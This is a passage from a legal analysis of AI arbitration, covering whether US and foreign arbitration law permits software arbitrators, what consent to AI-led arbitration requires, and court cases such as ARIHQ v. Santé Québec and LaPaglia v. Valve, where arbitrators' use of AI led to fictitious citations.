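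*Hall Street* is less decisive than this suggests. The Court was interpreting the FAA's list of grounds for review, but the FAA has no list of qualifications for arbitrators and mostly leaves the choice to the parties. *Hall Street* therefore helps only if other evidence shows that an arbitrator has to be a person. The comparison with an astrologer is also less decisive, because an AI system, like an arbitrator, reads both sides' evidence and gives reasons based on it.

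On balance, the other evidence favours reading "arbitrator" to mean a person. The dictionaries support that reading, section 7 gives arbitrators a power over witnesses, and the safeguard against partiality makes little sense unless the arbitrator is a human being or at least a company. A court that follows the Supreme Court's usual method would probably refuse to confirm an award if the contract named only software as arbitrator.

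A court might not uphold the limits on party choice. Judges have often favoured arbitration when the text was unclear, and Letters Blogatory gives an example from California. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou Sinotype* (2020), the state's supreme court considered whether parties could contract around a treaty on serving legal papers abroad, and upheld their agreement. The blogger, who had worked on the losing side, suspects that enthusiasm for arbitration influenced the result, and is reluctant to predict that those limits would hold in court.

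Horton and Evans agree that the FAA doesn't cover AI-only arbitration. Evans wants Congress to decide whether to authorise it and on what conditions, but Horton thinks the states can decide for themselves, because state arbitration law applies where the FAA does not. For instance, a state could permit AI arbitration between businesses and ban it in employment contracts.

If Broyde and Mei are right, states would have much less freedom to restrict AI arbitrators. The FAA overrides state laws that single out arbitration for hostile treatment, so a state might be unable to enforce a ban on them. Broyde and Mei present this as reassurance for parties who want to use AI. Horton considers it the main danger, because companies could put AI clauses in their contracts and states could do little about it.

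For now, Horton's approach might have the same effect as a national ban. About twenty states have adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, which defines an arbitrator as "an individual". Illinois, where the window dispute arose, still uses an older uniform act that lacks this definition but requires the arbitrators to sign the award. The subcontractor would therefore face much the same argument under state law.

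### Other countries' statutes

Some legislatures require an arbitrator to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. Others have passed laws that describe arbitrators as if they were human but don't require it.

| Position on AI-only arbitration | Law | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | France, domestic arbitration: Code of Civil Procedure, article 1450 | Only "une personne physique" (a natural person) with full civil rights may act |
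| Barred | Netherlands: Code of Civil Procedure, article 1023 | A "natuurlijke persoon" (natural person) with legal capacity may be appointed |
| Barred | Scotland: Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010, rule 3 | "Only an individual may act as an arbitrator" |
| Silent | UNCITRAL Model Law, article 12 | A "person" approached about an appointment must disclose possible conflicts |
| Silent | England: Arbitration Act 1996, section 26 | An arbitrator's authority "is personal and ceases on his death" |
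| Silent | Japan: Arbitration Act, article 21 | An arbitrator's mandate ends on death |
| Arguably open | France, international arbitration | The natural-person rule in article 1450 does not apply |
| Arguably open | United States: FAA | No definition of an arbitrator, and scholars disagree |

Under Article 1450, a company named in the contract may also organise the arbitration, but it can't decide the case. Naming Fortuna as the arbitrator would therefore fail in a domestic French dispute, though it might work under the FAA. Portugal and Scotland also require the arbitrator to be a natural person, and in Scotland the parties cannot contract out of the rule.

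In the countries marked "silent", someone defending an AI award could make the same argument as under the FAA and would meet the same objections. Those objections are particularly strong in England. A court there can remove an arbitrator who is "physically or mentally incapable" of conducting the case, and a 2025 amendment places the duty to disclose conflicts on the "individual" whom a party approaches. Horton counts England among the countries that require a natural person, citing a 2015 High Court case, *Crowther v Rayment*. The 1996 Act doesn't expressly require one, but English judges may already do so.

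The wording of Japan's statute also suggests a human arbitrator, since it makes it a crime for an arbitrator to take a bribe. The Model Law requires the arbitrator to sign the award. None of this wording mentions machines, and legislators may never have thought about them. Evans cites a 2025 survey of arbitration law in 11 jurisdictions, including Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which found that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator.

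France treats international arbitration differently. According to Evans, parties to an international case may appoint a legal entity as arbitrator. This removes the most explicit obstacle, but software isn't a legal entity, so the parties would still have to appoint a company. A French court would also have to accept that the company could leave the whole decision to a program.

### Choosing a permissive seat

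Parties who want an AI arbitrator could try choosing a seat whose law doesn't require a human. The builder and the subcontractor could name Paris as the seat, but France's rules on international arbitration apply only to disputes that involve international trade. A dispute between two Chicago firms about windows from Wisconsin doesn't, so article 1450 would probably still apply.

Section 202 of Title 9 of the U.S. Code generally excludes agreements between two American parties from the New York Convention unless their relationship has a reasonable connection with another country. Choosing a foreign seat doesn't create that connection. The subcontractor could therefore end up with a French document that isn't treated as an enforceable award in either country.

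The plan is more realistic if the builder buys its windows directly from a factory in Lyon and the two companies disagree about the price. Their dispute is international, and a Paris seat would avoid the natural-person rule. It would be better to name a company as arbitrator than its software. The builder and the factory would still be relying on the law not forbidding the appointment, and they might have to pay for the court case that decides whether it is allowed.

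Winning that case would protect the award only from annulment in France. If the builder's money is in Chicago, the factory would still need an American court to enforce the award, and that court may have its own objections.

### Naming a human who adopts the output

The other solution is for the software to write the decision and a named human to turn it into an award. Whether this works depends on what the contract requires the human to do.

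If the contract requires the retired lawyer to sign whatever the system produces, the award would have a human signature, but the lawyer would have decided nothing. Evans would treat this as replacing the arbitrator. Evans considers a human's adoption of AI output genuine only if the human reviews it, has the evidence and expertise to evaluate it, is free to reject it, and takes personal responsibility for the result. A lack of time, or institutional pressure to follow the software's recommendation, would count against finding the adoption genuine.

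If the contract instead tells the lawyer to study the file and then adopt, change or reject the draft, the award is much safer. Evans considers the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator permissible for this reason. Letters Blogatory calls such an arrangement "probably (though not certainly)" consistent with the FAA. But the arbitration is then only AI-led, so the parties have to pay for the human judgment they had hoped to do without.

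As a compromise, the parties might require the lawyer to adopt the software's output unless it is clearly wrong. Parties already limit arbitrators' choices in other ways. In baseball arbitration, for example, each side proposes a figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two, but the arbitrator still picks the figure that seems better. Under the compromise, the lawyer would have to sign an award that seemed mistaken if the mistake wasn't obvious. Evans argues that someone who only checks for obvious errors isn't acting as an arbitrator.

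Horton would probably object as well. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing offenders, provided that the score did not determine the outcome. Horton applies the same test to arbitrators, who could use AI as long as they did not treat its output as conclusive. Under the compromise, the output would be conclusive whenever the lawyer had doubts but couldn't call the draft clearly wrong.

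A narrower clause has a better chance. The contract could make the software's figure a term, as other contracts do with a published price index. It might set the deduction for late completion at whatever sum the system calculates from the site diary. The lawyer would still decide who caused the delay, whether the frames leaked, whether the system had the right diary, and what the builder owes in total. An arbitrator who applies such a clause is interpreting the contract, which is the arbitrator's job. But the more of the dispute the parties leave to the calculation, the more likely a court is to see the lawyer's role as a formality.

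Fortuna may already have someone who could take on this kind of role. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues mention a "final human reviewer" who helps protect Arbitrus from manipulation. Checking for tampering is different from deciding who should win, so the reviewer's signature would add little unless they also examined the merits of the case.

Parties who still prefer software alone can at least name a human to rehear the case if a court refuses to confirm the software's output. Without such a clause, the subcontractor could win, have a court refuse to confirm the result a year later, and then have to argue about who should decide the claim while the time limit for bringing it runs out.

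## What counts as agreeing to be judged by a machine

Much of the case for letting software arbitrate depends on the parties having chosen it. Broyde and Mei defend AI arbitration on the ground that informed, sensible adults have chosen it. A signature or a click shows that someone accepted a contract but is poor evidence that they were informed or had much of a choice. Consent should meet four conditions to justify binding someone to a machine's decision.

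1. The person knows that an AI system will decide the case or draft the decision.
2. The person understands what this changes, such as the loss of a hearing.
3. The person has a real alternative and could refuse at a bearable cost.
4. The person has agreed to this system, and not to whatever the provider later puts in its place.

American contract law is less demanding, so a court can enforce an arbitration clause that fails most of these conditions. Courts generally ask whether someone had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them, such as signing or clicking. If so, that person is bound even without having read the terms.

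### Two companies, before and after a dispute

Suppose the builder and the subcontractor have no earlier arbitration agreement. After falling out over the $20,000, they decide to use the AI-led process of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Rule R-4 requires both to sign. They know they are agreeing to a process that involves AI, and either can refuse and go to court. They also know what the dispute is about, so they can judge whether it depends on a witness's honesty, which a process without hearings would handle badly.

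The weak point in the parties' consent is their understanding of what they are agreeing to, because the AAA's website describes a larger role for the human arbitrator than rule R-2(c) provides. One plain sentence on the signature page explaining the arbitrator's role under the rule would fix this.

Even these two firms have not agreed to a specific version of the software, because no AAA rule requires the same model to be used until the award. This matters little if an update only fixes faults.

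Now suppose the firms chose AI-led arbitration in a contract they signed in December 2025, and a dispute arises in 2029. They knew about the AI and were free to negotiate another clause. But the AAA applies the rules in force on the day a case is filed, so what the firms understood in 2025 may no longer be true.

Insisting on the 2025 model would make little sense, because its developer may have withdrawn it and neither firm is likely to want an outdated one. People who agree in advance to human arbitration don't know who will hear their case either. They accept a way of choosing the arbitrator, and can object when they learn the name. Agreeing in advance to a newer model is reasonable on the same basis, provided the new model does the same job and the firms can find out what has changed.

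Applying the 2029 rules to the firms would be much harder to justify if those rules removed the human arbitrator, because the firms agreed to AI-led arbitration, not AI-only arbitration. A carefully drafted contract would guarantee a human arbitrator regardless of any change in the rules, and send the case to ordinary arbitration if the provider stops offering one.

A 2020 clause that only names the AAA is an easier case, because neither firm could have had the AI process in mind. Rule R-4 doesn't treat that clause as sufficient consent, and a respondent who declines the AI process gets ordinary arbitration.

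### The respondent who never answers

Suppose the contract has only that 2020 clause, and the builder ignores the AAA's notice. Rule R-4 provides that the case will proceed "even if no response is filed". That sentence appears under the item about submitting a brief response, and agreeing to the AI process is a separate item. The rule is most naturally read to mean that the case can proceed without the builder's response, but the AI process still needs the builder's agreement.

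The fee schedule supports this reading, since the AAA refunds a claimant if the respondent "does not consent", and someone who says nothing has not consented. But rule R-6 points the other way. It starts the timetable for submissions once the response deadline passes, without mentioning agreement, and the case then continues even if the builder submits nothing. Under rule R-1, only the AAA can interpret the rules, so the builder's protection depends on the AAA reading R-4 in the builder's favour.

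If the AAA treated silence as agreement, the builder's consent would meet none of the four conditions. The AAA sends its notices by email or through its platform, and the builder may never have opened them, so they may not have known they had the right to refuse.

But if the builder had already accepted AI-led arbitration in the contract, its silence is just a failure to defend the claim, and ordinary arbitrations also go ahead when a party stays away. A subcontractor relying on the older clause would be wise to get the builder's written consent or ask for the ordinary process. Otherwise the builder could later tell the court that it never agreed to let software draft the decision.

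### The customer who clicks "accept"

Suppose a customer signs up for a phone plan by ticking a box and later disputes a $60 charge. The terms send disputes to an arbitration provider "under its rules", and those rules assign the case to an AI system. The customer could have read the whole contract without finding any mention of AI. Horton expects some companies to introduce AI arbitration this way.

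This is a standard-form contract, which one side writes and offers without negotiation. The customer could try another company, but its terms may be much the same. A 2019 study that Horton cites found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies had arbitration clauses in their consumer contracts. The customer's consent is therefore weak on knowledge, understanding and alternatives. It also fails the fourth condition if the provider can change its rules or its software at any time.

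An American court might well enforce the clause anyway. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T for charging them about $30 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and ruled out class proceedings, in which one person claims on behalf of many. California's courts refused to enforce such terms in standard-form consumer contracts if customers alleged a scheme to cheat large numbers of people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule because class proceedings would make arbitration slower and more formal. Justice Scalia's majority opinion treated take-it-or-leave-it terms as a normal feature of consumer contracts.

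*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) applied the same approach to employees. Epic, a health software company, had emailed its staff an agreement that sent wage claims to individual arbitration, and told them that staying in their jobs would count as acceptance, so Lewis could refuse only by resigning. Jacob Lewis sued for overtime on behalf of himself and his colleagues, arguing that federal labour law protected their right to act together. The Court, again by five votes to four, enforced the agreement as written.

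Customers and employees can still argue that a clause is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. In California they must show both that the company obtained their agreement unfairly, through pressure or surprise, and that the terms themselves are unfair. The more they show of one, the less they need to show of the other. The FAA permits this defence because the defence applies to every kind of contract, but a court may not use it to treat arbitration clauses less favourably than other terms.

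A process with a human arbitrator is likely to count as arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act, so a state court probably couldn't reject it just because software drafts the awards. An AI-only process may fall outside the Act, which would leave the state free to ban it. Oddly, a customer could then have more protection against a clause that removes the human arbitrator than against one that keeps a human who does very little.

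### Why imposed arbitration could come first

Horton predicts that AI adjudication in the United States will spread through clauses that companies impose on consumers and employees, rather than through the courts. One reason is that courts face two legal obstacles that arbitrators don't. The Constitution requires federal judges to take an oath and receive a salary, which implies that they are human, and a court that gave no reasons might violate due process. Arbitrators often don't have to explain their awards, and courts have repeatedly held that due process doesn't apply to private arbitration.

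Another reason is that companies often arbitrate simple, repetitive claims, such as whether someone owes a debt or whether a driver is an employee or a contractor. Horton describes Blue J, a program that researchers built from 600 Canadian tax rulings to classify workers as employees or contractors. It asks the user 21 questions and takes about five minutes, and its developers reported that it was right more than 90% of the time. Horton thought that AI couldn't yet handle much beyond such cases, but the journal accepted the article before interest in ChatGPT surged. The AAA now offers a system that drafts awards in construction disputes, so companies may be able to automate more kinds of cases than Horton assumed.

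Companies could also save a great deal of money by having software decide thousands of cases at once instead of paying human arbitrators. After *Concepcion*, lawyers who couldn't bring class claims began filing thousands of individual ones, a tactic known as mass arbitration. Arbitration providers often charge the company about $1,500 for each claim. When more than 12,500 drivers filed claims against Uber, JAMS asked the company for $18 million. Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 claims.

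Szalai has a similar concern, although he disagrees with Horton about what the FAA allows. He points out that companies could easily rewrite their contracts to require AI arbitrators, and that existing clauses already keep people out of court and send them to arbitrators whose decisions are almost unreviewable. If Szalai is right that the FAA makes an AI arbitrator's awards binding, a company could require AI arbitration for consumer and workplace disputes, which he thinks AI doesn't suit, and still expect a court to enforce the clause.

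The AAA's service has so far been different because it handles disputes between businesses and asks both sides to agree. But the AAA expects it to expand eventually into consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government. If it does, opting in could become a term in a contract that only the company wrote.

### *Heckman v. Live Nation*

The Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* (2024) shows how a court may react when a company designs a procedure for mass claims and imposes it on its customers. The arbitrators were human, but much of the court's reasoning also applies to software. Ticket buyers brought a class action accusing Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of anticompetitive practices. The companies wanted the claims sent to New Era ADR, an online dispute resolution (ODR) provider founded in 2020.

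New Era offered subscriptions to companies worried about mass arbitration. Live Nation became its first subscriber on June 21, 2021, and New Era published its rules for mass claims later that day. On July 2, Ticketmaster changed its terms to send all disputes to New Era, including disputes over tickets people had already bought. Anyone who kept using the website accepted the change, and customers often had to return to the site to use their tickets.

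Under its rules, New Era grouped cases under a single arbitrator when more than five had issues in common. The arbitrator first decided three sample cases. The claimants' lawyers chose one, the company chose another, and the arbitrator set the method for choosing the third. The rulings then became precedent for everyone else in the group, including people who filed later.

Customers outside the sample cases had no right to take part in them, and the cases were confidential. A customer might learn of a ruling only when Live Nation used it against them, while Live Nation had the record of every sample case. Customers could ask to leave the group only after a settlement conference, and they had to show that their case had no issues in common with the others.

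The rules also made it hard to present a case. Claimants had no right to obtain documents from the company. They could normally upload ten files of up to 25 pages each, and their final arguments could not exceed 15,000 characters, or about five pages. The judges noted that the companies' filing on whether the case should go to arbitration was about 66,000 characters. New Era could replace the arbitrator at its own discretion. A party could appeal against an injunction, but not against the refusal of one, which in practice gave the right of appeal to the company.

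Ticketmaster's terms also left it to the arbitrator to decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce either that clause or the agreement as a whole, holding both unconscionable under California law. On how Ticketmaster had obtained agreement, the judges made findings that bear on all four conditions of consent:

- The terms promised individual arbitration, but the rules grouped cases together.
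- The rules were so confusing that Live Nation's experienced lawyer struggled to explain them in court.
- Ticketmaster was the only official seller for most large concerts, so fans who refused its terms usually couldn't buy a ticket from the original seller.
- Ticketmaster could change the terms without notice and apply the changes to old purchases.

The terms themselves were unfair because of the sample rulings, the limits on evidence and argument, the unequal right of appeal and the way New Era chose arbitrators. The court declined to remove the unfair parts and enforce the rest.

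The judges held, as a second and independent reason, that the FAA protects the one-to-one arbitration that Congress knew in 1925, and that New Era's procedure did not fit that description. *Concepcion* therefore didn't apply, and California could enforce its old rule against class waivers. Judge VanDyke, who would have decided the case on this point alone, reasoned that a contract to settle disputes by a game of ping-pong would not come under the Act just because it called the game arbitration.

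The Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) calls the decision flawed and argues that it depends on the unusual features of New Era's rules. The blog belongs to Mayer Brown, which represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the case. Its narrow reading is persuasive for the finding of unconscionability, which relied on many defects combined. But the decision's second reason could also apply to a fairer procedure that still decided claims in groups.

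An automated procedure could avoid the worst of these problems. Software can read each customer's evidence and decide each claim separately, so a company wouldn't need sample cases or tight page limits. This would look much more like one-to-one arbitration, so the court's second reason would be harder to apply.

Using one model for every claim could bring back part of the problem, though. If the model misreads a term in the phone contract, it may make the same mistake in the first case and the five-thousandth. The last customer's result would be largely settled before they filed, much as it was for the people bound by New Era's sample rulings. The company, unlike the customer, would have seen all the earlier awards. A provider that could replace the model whenever it liked would also have a power similar to New Era's power to replace arbitrators.

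VanDyke also pointed out that a New Era arbitrator who ruled the procedure invalid would have destroyed their employer's business and their own job. Automation would not remove this problem, because the provider that configures the software would still have a business to protect. A customer who says they never validly agreed to an AI arbitrator therefore has good reason to want a court to decide that point.

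### The European approach

European law gives much more weight to when a consumer agreed. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes some clauses that force consumers into arbitration.

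In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish mobile phone company began arbitration against a customer who had ended her contract early. The arbitration body gave her ten days to refuse and told her that she could go to court instead. She argued her case, lost, and only then challenged the clause. The European Court of Justice held that the national court had to annul the award if the clause was unfair, even though she had not raised the point before the arbitrator. If taking part in the arbitration didn't make an unfair clause binding, a consumer's silence after an AI-led filing is unlikely to do so.

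Under a 2013 directive on consumer dispute bodies, a consumer's agreement to use such a body does not bind them if they made it before the dispute arose and it would deprive them of the right to go to court. If the body can impose a solution, the consumer must know in advance that it will be binding and must specifically accept this. National law can bind the business without its specific acceptance. France goes further for arbitration clauses, which a business cannot enforce against someone who did not sign the contract for professional purposes. In England, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less.

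The phone customer's click would therefore do little to prevent a lawsuit over the $60 in most of Europe. It also wouldn't settle whether the company could use software to process the customer's personal data, because data-protection law has its own rules on consent.

### Whether a cheap forum is a good enough answer

Defenders of AI arbitration can reply that consumers already accept human arbitrators they know nothing about, and that a cheap forum may be better than none. Horton gives evidence for both points. Human arbitration is private and often produces no written reasons. AT&T had as many as 165 million customers but faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year between 2010 and 2019. People with small claims hardly use the existing system, so it may be unrealistic to compare AI with a careful human hearing.

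The reply doesn't show that consumers know a machine will decide. Someone who agrees to arbitration without knowing the arbitrator's name still expects a person, and usually learns who it is in time to object. Companies could easily fix this by mentioning the AI next to the "accept" button.

The reply about understanding is stronger, because few consumers could explain how a human arbitrator reaches a decision either. But AI arbitration carries a different risk. A company with access to the same model, or to a product like the AAA's Resolution Simulator, could test arguments and contract terms on hundreds of invented disputes, which it can't do with every human arbitrator it might face. Horton reviews studies that found that the companies that arbitrate most often in a forum are more likely to win there, and worries that automation could widen this advantage.

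The argument that a cheap forum is better than none is strongest on the question of alternatives, but it is easy to exaggerate the savings. Broyde and Mei estimate that AI could save an individual about $4,625 in a consumer case with a virtual hearing. They add up the filing fee, the case management fee, the hearing fee and the arbitrator's pay, as if the AI process were free. But they also say that the business pays the hearing fee, and in the AAA consumer cases that Horton discusses, the median fee for claimants was $0. So most of the saving would probably go to the company, though a consumer might still gain from a faster decision.

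Even a large saving would show only that the forum is useful to consumers, not that they chose it. Broyde and Mei partly accept this point, since they defend the choice of an AI arbitrator when the clause has no one-sided or unconscionable terms. Their defense does not cover many of the clauses that worry Horton and Szalai.

Consumers who agree to human arbitration accept a method of appointing the arbitrator rather than a particular person, so they could reasonably accept a method of choosing the model, even if the model changes after they agree. They would need to know which version will decide their case and have a chance to object to it, as they can with a human arbitrator. New Era's customers lacked this protection because the company could change the terms and the provider could replace the arbitrator.

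A company that believes its AI forum is good for customers could commit itself to using the forum and let each customer choose whether to use it after a dispute arises. A customer with a $60 claim might gladly accept a free decision within a week. But the company could no longer force thousands of unwilling claimants into the same system, and according to Horton, the power to do so is one of its main reasons for wanting AI arbitration.

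## When an arbitrator's use of AI invalidates the award

Most arbitration agreements don't mention AI. The parties choose a human arbitrator, who may then use a language model without telling them. If the losing side finds out, it can argue that the person it chose did not really decide the case.

The argument relies on the arbitrator's personal mandate. Parties choose an arbitrator for their own knowledge and judgment, so the arbitrator may not delegate the decision without the parties' consent. The builder and the subcontractor chose a retired construction lawyer, and either could fairly object if the lawyer let someone else decide the case. But neither would expect the lawyer to type the award or find every precedent alone. Courts first had to decide how much help is too much in cases where arbitrators had used human assistants.

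### Tribunal secretaries

Arbitrators in large cases often appoint a secretary, usually a junior lawyer, to organise the file, summarise the arguments and sometimes draft parts of the award. In July 2014, three arbitrators sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, partly because it believed that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had done the arbitrators' work. Valasek had billed more hours than any of the arbitrators, and a linguist hired by Russia concluded from the writing style that he had written about 70% of the awards' main sections.

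The Hague District Court annulled the awards in 2016 because it thought the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the assistant's role. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020. It reasoned that even if Valasek had drafted much of the text, the arbitrators had adopted and taken responsibility for it, so the decision was still theirs. The Dutch Supreme Court let that part of the ruling stand in 2021.

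The English High Court took a similar approach in *P v Q* (2017). The chairman of a London tribunal had mistakenly sent one side's law firm an email meant for the tribunal's secretary, asking for a reaction to that side's latest letter. The firm's client asked the court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that the tribunal had left too much to the secretary. Mr Justice Popplewell refused. He held that an arbitrator may hear a secretary's opinion as long as the arbitrator then makes an independent decision. He thought it best practice not to ask a secretary for opinions on the merits, but failing to follow that practice did not by itself justify removing an arbitrator.

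Under these rulings, who decided the case matters much more than who wrote the award. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) describes a similar distinction in institutional rules. The London Court of International Arbitration says tribunals may "under no circumstances" delegate the decision, but its guidance lets a secretary prepare a first draft of the award if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises. The International Chamber of Commerce is stricter on paper, since its arbitrators must still personally review the file and draft their decisions.

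An arbitrator's secretary is a named person with duties of independence and confidentiality, and the parties can object to the appointment. A language model has no such duties, even if an arbitrator could argue that it is just a cheaper secretary. Aceris Law also points out that the arbitrator may not know where the model's answer came from or what happens to the documents.

### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

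On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. The law firm Noerr describes this as the first known annulment because of AI.

Centre de Santé Osman runs a home for adults on behalf of the public health system. It claimed about CAD 1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had beds available but no residents. Under a national agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had to give written notice of any dispute within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021, and ARIHQ did not give notice until August 1, 2024. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as too late.

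ARIHQ and Osman gave the court two reasons to annul the award. The first was that it violated public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts to change the time limits for lawsuits, which is three years for a breach of contract. Sheehan rejected this argument because a court may not annul an award for an error of law, even one about a rule of public policy, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, because the 90-day limit applied to giving notice of a claim rather than to suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice rule in a construction case.

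The second argument was that Jeanniot had departed from the agreed procedure by delegating part of the decision to generative AI. The health authority replied that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure doesn't list AI among the grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that a serious departure from the agreed procedure is a ground, and that parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to that arbitrator's own decision.

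He also explained that arbitrators should write the reasons themselves because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. They can still use clerks, research assistants and help with citations, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting.

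The five authorities that Jeanniot used to support his own reasoning (a law article, three court decisions and an arbitration award) were all fictitious. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, nobody could find the article, and the legal information service SOQUIJ confirmed that the award did not exist.

The health authority argued that the court needed an expert witness before it could find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed and applied the ordinary civil standard, under which a fact only has to be more likely than not. Because every legal authority cited was false, he found that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide and abandoned his role of reviewing the result.

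Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who could still decide that Osman's claim was too late. He also said that not every award that contains false references or was drafted with AI's help should be annulled. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how it affected the award, so an award might survive if the arbitrator made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, draws a stricter lesson from the judgment.

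### Whether the arbitrator delegated the decision

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. He said he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add more authorities. He admitted he had not checked them, because he had "relied in good faith" on the service. The judgment does not discuss this account.

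The invented cases are strong evidence that Jeanniot used AI, but they fit his account and Sheehan's equally well, because AI can invent five sources while writing a whole award or while adding support to a finished one. The award itself is ambiguous. Its early paragraphs defend the deadline on freedom of contract grounds and don't cite any of the invented sources, though AI could have written those paragraphs too. Later paragraphs describe what the invented decisions held, so AI probably wrote some of the reasoning as well as the footnotes.

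The evidence therefore doesn't show that software decided who won. If a human research assistant had made up the same five sources, most people would call Jeanniot careless, but few would conclude that the assistant had decided the case.

The annulment is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the award lacked reasons, because a court then doesn't have to guess who made the decision. Sheehan mentioned an earlier case in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld an annulment on that ground. By his own account, Jeanniot signed an award that relied on legal authorities he had never read, which is close to giving no legal reasons. He could reply that his argument about freedom of contract was itself a reason.

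It is also uncertain whether the breach affected the outcome. Sheehan held that it probably had a significant impact, because someone could reasonably think that checking the sources would have made Jeanniot reconsider. But a careful search might have led him to the real decision on the 120-day notice rule, which supports the same result, though the judgment also mentions another arbitrator who had reached the opposite conclusion on the same issue. Jeanniot might therefore have changed his mind, but it is harder to say that he probably would have.

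### How other countries might treat such an award

There is no sign of an appeal in the Quebec case, or of a later annulment elsewhere for the same reason. But the Quebec rule closely resembles one in the UNCITRAL Model Law, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, so the judgment could influence courts in many countries. Those courts are likely to differ mainly in how much harm they require the losing party to show.

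In Germany, a departure from the agreed procedure can invalidate an award only if it presumably affected the award, according to Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*. In England, the losing party must show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, which, according to Mayer Brown, means the tribunal might well have decided differently without it. Osman would have a reasonable argument under the English test, since another arbitrator did decide differently.

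Under English law, it also matters who introduced the false cases. A party that failed to check cases the other side cited during the arbitration may lose the right to complain about them, because looking up a citation takes only minutes. If the false cases first appeared in the award, the party had no earlier chance to object.

### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

An award is much harder to challenge without invented precedents to point to, as an American case shows. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online shop, and claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had cost him an extra $3,266.72. An AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected it in January 2025.

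LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. His lawyer argued in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) that Saydah had combined the claims without consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

The evidence for the third argument was mostly circumstantial. Saydah had told the parties that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, with Christmas and New Year in between. The award also contained statements that appeared nowhere in the record. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with "horror elements", which the petition called false because Roblox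 is a children's game. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT who wrote the Roblox paragraph, and the response was that its awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence. The model could not look up whether it had produced the paragraph, so its answer was only a guess based on style, and many people write awkward and repetitive prose. The Roblox statement isn't clearly false either, because users have made many horror games on the platform.

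Another, more suspicious sentence in the award says a cloud gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft began "just last year", but the companies announced it in May 2019. Saydah might have copied the phrase from an old article, or a model might have reproduced it from old training data. In either case, it would be reasonable to complain that he used material neither side had a chance to answer.

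Valve replied that the clerk's test was the only evidence. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting citations invented by AI. The petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the words seem to come from an annotation printed with the case.

The annotation would have helped LaPaglia if his lawyer had cited it correctly. In the case it describes, a court set aside an award because the arbitrators had let others examine the accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers themselves. An arbitrator who relies on software's summary of the invoices without opening them does much the same thing.

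No judge has ruled on whether an arbitrator's use of AI invalidates an award. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on December 9, 2025, because the court had no jurisdiction.

### Why small awards rarely reach a federal court

Under *Badgerow v. Walters*, LaPaglia needed a separate reason for a federal court to hear his petition. He argued that his federal antitrust claims against Valve were enough, but the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument in *Badgerow*.

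Denise Badgerow, a financial adviser, lost an arbitration over her dismissal and asked a Louisiana state court to annul the award. Her opponents moved the case to a federal court because one of her original claims was under federal law. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a federal court deciding whether it has jurisdiction to confirm or annul an award must look only at the application, not the original dispute. Such an application is usually about rights under the arbitration agreement, which state contract law governs. When someone asks a court to order arbitration, however, the court does consider the original dispute, because section 4 of the FAA requires it to assess its jurisdiction as if there were no arbitration agreement.

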